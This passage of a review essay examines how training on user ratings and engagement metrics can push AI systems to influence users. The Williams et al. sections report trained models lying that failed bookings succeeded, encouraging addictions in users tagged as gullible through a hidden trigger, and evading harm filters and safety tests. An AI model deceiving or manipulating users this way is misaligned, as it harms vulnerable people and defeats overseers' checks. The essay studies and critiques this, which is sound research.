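A short horizon can prevent the slow influence in Bob's case but encourage influence that is rewarded immediately. If changing someone's mind takes 50 steps, a system trained over ten steps can't complete the plan during training or be rewarded for it. Clickbait, however, gets a high rating now and lowers the user's opinion of every later recommendation. A system with a horizon of one would serve it every time, while a system with a longer horizon would take the later ratings into account and avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues think sycophancy in chatbots can also arise at a horizon of one, because flattery can win approval for the response that contains it.

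A longer horizon also makes slower strategies available. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might find that the policy with the highest reward is now to encourage a compulsive habit.

The same kind of influence can earn more than leaving the user alone at some horizons, but less at shorter and longer ones. In one of their examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points and leaving the user alone totals 5. Influence is ahead by 10 to 6 at six steps and by 19 to 15 at 15 steps, but behind by 15 to 16 at 16 steps. A developer who wanted to rule out this influence by adjusting the horizon would have to know those numbers in advance, and an assistant could have many kinds of influence, each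 with different numbers.

A system's horizon is also hard to determine. Many recommender systems choose one item at a time, but they do so by predicting a long-term result, such as how long the user will stay. The developer then retrains the predictor on data from the latest version. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Real predictions are noisy and real users change for other reasons, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating a system's horizon as that of the longest-term measure it optimises. By that standard, a developer that trains on single responses but releases whichever version brings the most people back after a week has a horizon of at least a week.

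### Hidden incentives and selection

Selecting between versions of a system can reward changing the user even if no version was trained to look ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before chatbots were in wide use. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system causes. It can be harmless or useful, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making readers more predictable, or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

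Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training will act on. An incentive to influence readers exists if influencing them would raise the score, but it may be hidden, meaning that the learning method would not respond to it. For example, training a recommender only on the next click doesn't account for how today's article changes the reader by tomorrow.

To test whether an incentive stays hidden, researchers used a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current step's reward by half a point and raises the next step's by a full point. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and with the basic training method nearly all did. The researchers then trained a population of programs and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large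 populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each still learned from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices, so they scored well and were copied.

This supports the argument that A/B tests alone could push an assistant towards flattery. A version that makes its users keener during the first half of a test gets better results in the second half, and the developer keeps the version that did best. The support is limited because the simulations selected among programs repeatedly, while a chatbot developer compares a handful of candidates for each release. But a hidden incentive can affect behaviour without selection. In three of five runs without it, a standard method called Q-learning mostly cooperated, even though it was set to maximise only immediate reward.

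Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Selection made the recommender's predictions improve faster and readers' interests change sooner and by more. The extra change appeared only with fairly accurate recommenders, those above 60%. Because the simulated readers were built so that seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic, the experiment shows that selection can amplify a shift in readers' interests, but not how real readers respond.

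They proposed rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. An equivalent for chatbots might be to move users between versions every day of an A/B test. That would weaken the link between a version's influence and its score, but would also make it much harder to trace harm that develops slowly to the version that caused it.

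### Eight definitions of alignment

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should maximise.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each step | Show theories, from three steps on | Often rewards influence |
| Final | The user at the end | Show theories, at any horizon | Ignores every earlier version of the user |
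| Initial | The user at the start | Leave him alone | Can lock in a bad start |
| Natural shifts | The user as he would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The user now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Serves clickbait |
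| Privileged | One version, chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

The last of these, which they propose themselves, accepts a policy only if every version of the user considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits some influence on the user. For example, a user called Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

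The cautious definitions look less appealing in another example from the appendix, which has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an app can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates it at +100 and wants the app to nudge her even on days when she won't feel like it. Many people would want the app to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone, because of what they think of exercise and conspiracy theories. No formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can give both answers, because those are the same in both cases.

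All eight definitions fail in some way, but Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People help friends, pupils and patients to change without a theory of which version of a person should count, and they generally do it in ways that others find acceptable. Societies also live with proofs that no perfect method exists for combining different people's preferences. On this view, designers should aim for acceptable trade-offs. Their two main options are to act only where every version of the user would agree, which risks doing very little, or to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks being wrong.

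The comparison with human helpers is only partly encouraging. A teacher who has a bad influence on a pupil may hear about it from parents, colleagues, or the pupil years later. An assistant that learns only from ratings given during use gets no such correction. To provide it, a developer would need judgements from outside the conversation or from long after it, such as delayed ratings.

### Retraining on the users a model has changed

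Developers also train assistants repeatedly, each time on feedback from people who have been using the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model's predictions change the thing it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a reward model predicts what users will approve of, and the assistant trained with it may change what they approve of.

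Write $\phi$ for the model's parameters and $D(\phi)$ for the data that people produce once the developer has released it. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model fits a data point $Z$. Each round of retraining finds the model that best fits the data from the previous release:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\phi_t)}\, \ell(Z; \phi)$$

If the new model is the same as the old one, the process has reached a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

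$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best model, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The condition roughly means that people must not react too strongly to a change in the model. When it holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever.

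A stable model is the best fit to the data it has produced, but another model might produce data that it could fit even better. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that favour opposite sides and become more lopsided as the model's predictions become more extreme. If the coins' natural bias is $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of their response to predictions, retraining settles on a predicted bias of $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, whereas predicting $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ gives the lowest error. When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance for each coin's favoured side, which matches the true chance. The lowest-error model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. It overstates the bias but still does slightly better overall because its more extreme predictions make the coins easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable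 and lowest-error models must be close together when people react only weakly to the model.

Even a model that is stable and optimal in this sense can be bad for the people who produce the data. Suppose users left to themselves would most like a flattery level of 2 out of 10, and each point of flattery in the current version raises the level they like by half a point. A developer starts with no flattery and sets each new version to the level users currently like. The versions have levels of 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4. At 4, users get exactly the level they like, so no other level would fit their tastes better and retraining changes nothing. The developer's data would not show that the assistant had doubled its users' taste for flattery.

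The convergence theorem does not carry over directly to language models because it requires a loss with a single smooth valley, which theirs lacks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making people's data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Both versions assume that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data each time, which leaves out the effect of habit. A person who has used an assistant for six months may respond to it differently from someone who signed up yesterday, even if the model hasn't changed.

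### Simulated users and real ones

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared, in simulation, a recommender trained only to satisfy users' current preferences with one also penalised for shifting those preferences. In one set of runs, the unpenalised recommender scored higher by the preferences users had at each moment (7.49 against 5.28). It scored much lower by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 6.21) and by the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, a stand-in for natural change (−1.09 against 4.57).

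Those users were simulated, so the result depends on how the team modelled them. The team assumed that a fixed formula links what people want to what they choose, and that people with the same preferences respond to recommendations in the same way. The recommender had to infer preferences from each user's history. Any of these assumptions may be false for real chatbot users, and the theory makes several more.

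Good evidence shows that preferences can change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people came to value what they had chosen, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The wording of a question also changed people's answers. Most of this research concerns ordinary choices, surveys and older media. The paper also separates short-term wants from practical goals, identity and values, whereas the models combine all of these into a single state of mind. An assistant might give someone a taste for praise without changing their values. That person could still notice and object to the change, whereas believing Bob never would.

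The most important assumption is that changed users give more positive feedback, and none of these papers tests it on people using chatbots. It may not hold for every kind of feedback. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen reported that people in long-running studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. If their ratings followed their enjoyment, training on thumbs-up ratings would discourage this change, but choosing between versions of an assistant by how often users return would encourage it. The theory allows for both cases, but a developer would need to know which kinds of feedback rise and which fall as users change.

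The papers also leave open how quickly chatbot users change, how long the change lasts, and how much people differ. Bob turns into a believer in one step and recovers in one step if the system leaves him alone. If real changes took months and faded within days, influencing users would increase total reward much less often. "Leaving the user alone" also has no clear meaning when someone has just asked an assistant for advice, because refusing to answer or giving a bland reply affects the person too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline can be hard to define in practice, although several of their eight definitions depend on it.

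The calculations identify the policy that earns the most approval, but training may not find it. An assistant might never try the right sequence of actions, or might earn more approval by being helpful. Williams and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such policies, using simulated users who gave thumbs-up ratings.

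## Training a model on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had been through safety training and already behaved well. They were looking for feedback gaming, in which an assistant wins positive feedback by means that do not serve the user, such as deceiving them or encouraging a harmful wish. They call a user gameable if these methods would get a good rating from that person.

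### The training cycle

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The assistant talked with simulated users, usually in 160 conversations for each kind of situation. Every conversation started from a different prompt.
2. A second language model, with instructions to take the user's point of view, scored the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. Out of 160 conversations, this left ten of each.
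4. A training algorithm made the assistant's responses in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely. The new version then began the next round.

The researchers repeated this until the scores stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest scores, which is the one a developer would probably release. They used scores because language models were very bad at giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down only occasionally, as people do. A company that releases a version, collects ratings, retrains and releases again goes through much the same cycle.

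The algorithm in the fourth step was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Unlike the standard recipe, KTO doesn't need people to compare answers to the same prompt, so it can learn from a thumbs-up on a single answer. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it compares the current model's probability of giving that response, $\pi$, with the probability under a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

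$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If $r$ is positive, training has made the response more likely. A response with a thumbs-up then has the value

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r - z)}}$$

and a response with a thumbs-down has the same formula with $z - r$ in place of $r - z$. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise these values. Here $z$ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference copy overall, so a response has to become more likely by more than the general drift to count as a gain. The constant $\beta$, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments, controls how soon the value levels off. Once a response has become much more likely, making it likelier still adds little. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each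 further gain less.

### Four settings

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 starting prompts for 28 types of situation in four settings. In the first experiments, all the simulated users were gameable.

| Setting | Types of situation | Starting prompts | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes |
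| Booking help | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | To hide failed bookings |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | To talk hesitant users into risky acts |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with any view, however extreme |

The booking setting shows most clearly how this happens. A user wants a table for two at a restaurant called Skyline Vista, at 7:30 on a Friday evening, for an anniversary. The assistant tries to reserve one with a booking tool, which always fails in this setting. Only the assistant sees the error message, which includes an instruction not to give false information.

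Before training, the assistant usually reports such problems, and simulated users tend to score it poorly for this. But its replies vary at random, and some presumably play down the error or skip over it. Replies that score better end up in the top sixteenth, so the next version produces more like them. By the end of training, the assistant tells the couple that it has booked their table and wishes them a wonderful evening. They would find out that this was false at the restaurant, long after giving their rating.

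The assistant learned two other ways to avoid admitting an error. It sometimes questioned whether the user should book at all, and sometimes asked for more details as if it had never tried to book.

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling, stealing or taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting it. After training, the assistant told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that taking a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. In the political setting, users of four ideologies asked leading questions. The original model already tended to agree with them, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme of them.

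The advice setting is closest to the theory of changing users, because the assistant's first reply can affect what the user does before the next rating. Another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the risky act, and users who did always reported enjoying it. One simulated transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The trained assistant said that missing one dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped it, came back delighted, and was inclined to rate the next reply highly.

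The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This was not obvious in advance, because the original model almost always behaved well outside the advice setting and the algorithm could find new behaviour only through random variation in the model's answers.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mix of gameable users, who still rewarded validation, and others who rewarded honest and constructive help. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant with memory might keep. The notes described gameable users as easily led or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

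Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving well with the other 98%. Williams and colleagues report that it treated gameable users about as badly when they were rare as when they were common.

The team showed the difference with a fictional restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. They tested the same message twice, changing only the character traits in the notes about him. When the notes described him as open to feedback about his anger, the assistant praised him for admitting the problem and suggested exploring its causes. When they described him as suggestible, it said his staff and family were weak and he should yell at them more often.

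Some invented scores show why training favours this split. Suppose gameable users, who make up 2% of the total, rate validation 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates validation 2 and honest advice 8. An assistant that is honest with everyone averages 7.90, and one that validates everyone averages 2.14. One that validates gameable users and is honest with the rest averages 8.02. The developer would see a gain of only 0.12 points over the honest assistant, but the new assistant would be harming every gameable user who asked it for help.

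The number of gameable conversations may matter more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training text mentions the city, and Williams and colleagues expect that it can learn about gameable users in the same way. If a service collected a million ratings and only 0.1% came from gameable users, the model would still have a thousand examples to learn from.

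The word "gullible", or something close to it, might have made the task too easy, so the team tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described character. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful with them at first.

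In another test, both groups started with identical messages and the model had no notes, so it had to tell users apart from their replies. It did this less accurately, and its answers were harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. So an assistant may not need a stored memory to target people, but when it is unsure who they are, it can also harm users who would never have rewarded it.

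### Personalisation with a hidden trigger

This is personalisation in that the assistant gives each group of users the behaviour that group rewards. It also resembles a backdoor, the computer security term for hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Here the cue was a trait in a user's notes. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but this behaviour came from training on ratings, without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues describe personalisation and backdoors as "two sides of the same coin". They add that people's feedback could, perhaps by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only with users who share their profile.

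This harm involves two of the routes from user to assistant. Training on ratings creates the harmful behaviour, and stored notes determine who receives it. Paid raters create less of this risk because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that most raters share but not those of a particular rater.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user states an opinion. The other measures how much its feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user likes the work. The toxicity test measures how often a model completes a sentence in a toxic way. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

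| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

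The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. The test prompts contain no notes about a vulnerable user, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. Even if 2% of the prompts included such notes, the harmful behaviour would barely change the average score.

A second weakness of the tests is that they can miss even untargeted deception. The booking model learned to deceive all its users, yet it scored the same as the original model because the tests cover quiz answers and poems, not whether an assistant tells the truth about a failed reservation. Learned behaviour also spread to a new task, as the model trained to give bad advice lied about bookings, which it had never trained on.

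One remedy would be to include each user's stored notes in safety tests. When a reader proposed this, the team replied that such tests would take few enough resources to run periodically and would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour. Outside testers would find this testing harder, because they don't have the developer's training conversations and may not know which traits to try.

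Reading the model's reasoning may not expose the problem. When the researchers asked a trained model to write down its reasons before replying, it nearly always argued that its harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but still recommended the drug, adding that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The model had not written out its reasoning during training, so the ratings had affected that reasoning indirectly. The researchers caution that such text may not show how a model reaches its answers, but a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

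### Why the remedies fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of examples that teach models to avoid harmful answers. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but they improved the test scores, as the table shows for therapy talk. A developer who relied on those scores would conclude that the model had become safer than the original, even though it still encouraged people's addictions.

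The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The team tried several versions, including giving the filter a list of written principles, rating harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere, and none solved the problem.

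In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim falsely that it had made a booking, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to an international film festival and was a little worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This is arguably worse than the lie, because the user would eventually discover the lie, but someone who decides against a festival has no reason to suspect that a booking error prompted the advice.

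The filter missed this even though it was told in its instructions that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole. As long as concealment earns good ratings, an assistant blocked from one form of it can find another.

Filtering failed for a different reason in therapy talk and the political setting. The filter caught most of the harmful conversations in both, and by the end of training it was rejecting nearly all of those in therapy talk, but the assistant still became harmful. Williams and colleagues think it learned from differences among the conversations that remained. For example, if a slightly indulgent reply and a stricter one both pass the filter, and users consistently prefer the indulgent one, training pushes the assistant towards indulgence,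 and the approved examples don't show how much is too much.

If this explanation is right, removing every harmful example from a set of ratings isn't enough to make the set safe. The developer would also have to check that people don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, which is much harder. In these two settings, the filter could still be used after training to block harmful replies before users see them.

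Someone at Carroll's talk suggested training a model to recognise users whose ratings can be gamed, then leaving their conversations out of the training data. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the trained model's reasoning sometimes mentioned the relevant trait. If the detector worked, this filtering would remove the reward for targeting such users in therapy conversations. It would not help with bookings, because no user can see the failed tool call, so every user's rating can be gamed.

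### How much the experiment shows

The most obvious objection is that the users were simulated. The researchers instructed the gameable users to reward validation, so it is not surprising that an assistant trained on their ratings learned to provide it. The booking tool always failed, and risky acts always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that measuring how often it occurs would require real use. They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a small minority of people rating this way is enough to produce the behaviour.

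This reply makes a persuasive case that such people exist, but a less persuasive one that a model would learn to identify them in training. Some users surely do reward an assistant for telling them what they want to hear, and users can't mark down a failure they can't see. But in the experiment, one conversation in eight produced a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and gameable users followed a consistent rule. Real users rate conversations much less often, and someone who likes encouragement one day may resent it the next. A large service has far more conversations to learn from, which may make up for this, but the experiment doesn't test that.

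The team did not train on real users because releasing a series of increasingly harmful models would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real evaluators that its wrong answers were right. That study used paid evaluators and lower-stakes questions. It supports the claim that training can teach models to fool people, but does not show that models would learn to single out vulnerable users.

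Another objection is that the main model was small. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training, even though the researchers spent less effort adjusting the method for them, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of Llama. But even the largest of these models is small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognising gameable users, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

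The conversations were also short, with only one or two replies from the assistant. When the team tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the shorter version. The team attributes this to its training method and expects manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment provides no evidence for it and does not test the slow influence described in the theory.

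For the same reason, the experiment mainly covers the half of the feedback loop in which ratings change the assistant. The users' underlying tastes stayed fixed. The researchers chose the term "gaming" partly because the assistant exploited flaws in how people rate, without causing deep or lasting changes in what they want. Even the transplant patient changed only a decision and a mood. A model that can have this effect in two replies might have a larger one over two months, but testing that would require users whose preferences can change.

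### Later experiments

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when models competed for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the preferred versions. Another model then checked the texts for problems such as false product claims and disinformation. These became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

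The effect varied widely. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. False claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% in a version that was barely better at winning customers, so some of the increase may have come from the extra training itself rather than from pleasing the audience.

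El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. This shows that a model trained to appeal to a simulated audience can also appeal to people. The comparisons provide little evidence about harm, because the rate of false claims in those pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The study rewarded models for winning over a majority, so it could not show whether they would learn to target a minority.

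The heart-reaction experiment at Meta used feedback from real users and a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request. They tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. Even with the separate safety reward model, safety declined somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

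Nothing in that experiment resembled the advice to the chef. The assistant became more cheerful and mildly gamed the feedback by saying needless goodbyes. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be especially likely to reward validation. Han and colleagues compared results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so they would probably have missed it if the assistant had treated a small group of vulnerable people differently.

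## Meta's characters: fifteen model versions trained for engagement

Between January 2024 and spring 2025, another team at Meta trained fifteen successive versions of a language model for engagement. The model powers AI characters, which people create by writing a name, traits and instructions, and can share on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues described the work in March 2026 under the name CharacterFlywheel. They were unusually open about the goal, writing that they optimised the models "directly for product engagement metrics".

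### One turn of the flywheel

Engagement can't be used directly as a training score because it measures a person's behaviour over a week rather than a single response. The team compared its task to climbing a mountain of unknown shape. The climber tests the nearby ground to find which way is up, takes a step and tests again.

Each cycle starts with the public's conversations with the current version. Meta's software removes near-duplicates and conversations that fail privacy and safety filters. It also adjusts the mixture so that no character supplies more than 3% of the data and at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges. Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and choose the more engaging of two responses. Some chat with the characters themselves and compare responses as they go. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor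 responses.

The team trains reward models on these choices in the standard way. Several chat models, including a larger one that Meta doesn't use in the product, then write alternative responses to recent user messages. The reward model scores these responses, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough, which is called rejection sampling. The team fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, on these examples mixed with safety data and general material. It then does a small round of training for urgent fixes, followed by reinforcement learning with real conversations as the prompts.

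A candidate that passes offline tests goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic, while another 10% stays on the current version. Once Meta releases the new version, users' conversations with it supply the data for the next cycle. After the public launch on 29 July 2024, Meta released a new version every three to six weeks.

The team also used A/B tests to help choose its training methods. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest version, rather than with older versions, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. A different training algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%, so the team switched to it. Every later version inherited the methods chosen this way, so any tendency of A/B tests to favour flattery could affect how models are trained as well as which finished model is chosen.

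Reinforcement learning itself looked only one response ahead, with the earlier conversation fixed, but a week of use decided which models and methods survived.

### Breadth and depth

Written as formulas for a group of $n$ people, the team's two measures of engagement are

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{active periods}_i}{\text{periods in the week}} \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\text{total use by everyone}}{\text{number of people with any use}}$$

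Suppose each test group has four people, a period is a day, and the team measures use by messages sent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Version | Days active | Messages sent | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7, 2, 1, 0 | 70, 10, 4, 0 | 10/28 = 36% | 84/3 = 28 |
| Candidate A | 7, 4, 1, 0 | 90, 14, 4, 0 | 12/28 = 43% | 108/3 = 36 |
| Candidate B | 7, 2, 0, 0 | 70, 10, 0, 0 | 9/28 = 32% | 80/2 = 40 |

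Meta reports lift, the percentage change from the current version. Candidate A has a lift of 20% in breadth and 29% in depth because people came back more and wrote more. Candidate B has a larger lift in depth, 43%, but only because it put off the most casual user, who no longer counts in the average. Nobody wrote more messages. The team needs both measures because depth alone would not show that breadth fell by 10%.

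A single person can also largely determine the result. Candidate A's heaviest user went from 70 messages to 90, which accounts for most of the candidate's gain in depth. The gain is the same whether that person was enjoying a long fantasy story or avoiding their friends.

### A reply within ten minutes

The team also trained a model to estimate the probability, called p(continue), that a user will reply to a character's message within ten minutes. Every message produces a yes or a no, but this doesn't reliably show whether the user was satisfied, because people may reply to complain ("that's not what I asked") or leave because they got what they wanted.

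The team built similar predictors for hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. It concluded that none of them was suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and listed several reasons:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reward the full answer that follows, so the predictor prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT.
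- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get a different balance of positive and negative feedback from others, such as image requests. A predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the response.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can affect the score of the latest response.

Annotators' choices therefore remained the main reward. They are less noisy, and the team can choose which comparisons to collect. The team used p(continue) and the thumbs-up predictor only as extra scores in rejection sampling, so users' replies still influenced which responses the model learned to imitate.

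Han and colleagues made the opposite choice for Meta AI by using predicted hearts directly in reinforcement learning. The resulting assistants said goodbye more often and ended only about half as many responses with a follow-up question. Rewarding replies would presumably have the opposite effect, encouraging questions and cliffhangers and leaving fewer natural places to stop, even though both signals seem to measure liking.

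Keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning also makes only a limited difference, because annotators were told to pick the more engaging response. In a small study, p(continue) and the thumbs-up predictor correlated highly with the reward model trained on those picks. The picks were a cleaner signal for the same goal, and the annotators had no particular reason to consider whether a response was good for the user.

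The annotators often disagreed about what is engaging. When the team had three annotators judge each pair, a trained reward model matched a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs where all three agreed, it matched them 71% to 73% of the time.

### Eight public releases

| Version | Released | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
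|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
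| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues summarise the results as seven of eight versions improving both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Their detailed figures show that only six improved both, because version 8 fell marginally in breadth and version 12 fell in depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both. The largest gains in breadth and depth came from different versions.

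Still, the effect would be large if each release kept its gain over the one before. The eight gains would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth in eight months. These estimates are probably too high, since some of the extra use in a test week may be curiosity about something new. The team's chart of cumulative engagement rises over nine months, but it shows no absolute numbers, and the team says model updates were not the only cause.

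Some of the gain came from pictures rather than conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9 gained in total. In version 10 the character could also send pictures without being asked, and the team says this was the main reason for that version's gain.

### Version 12

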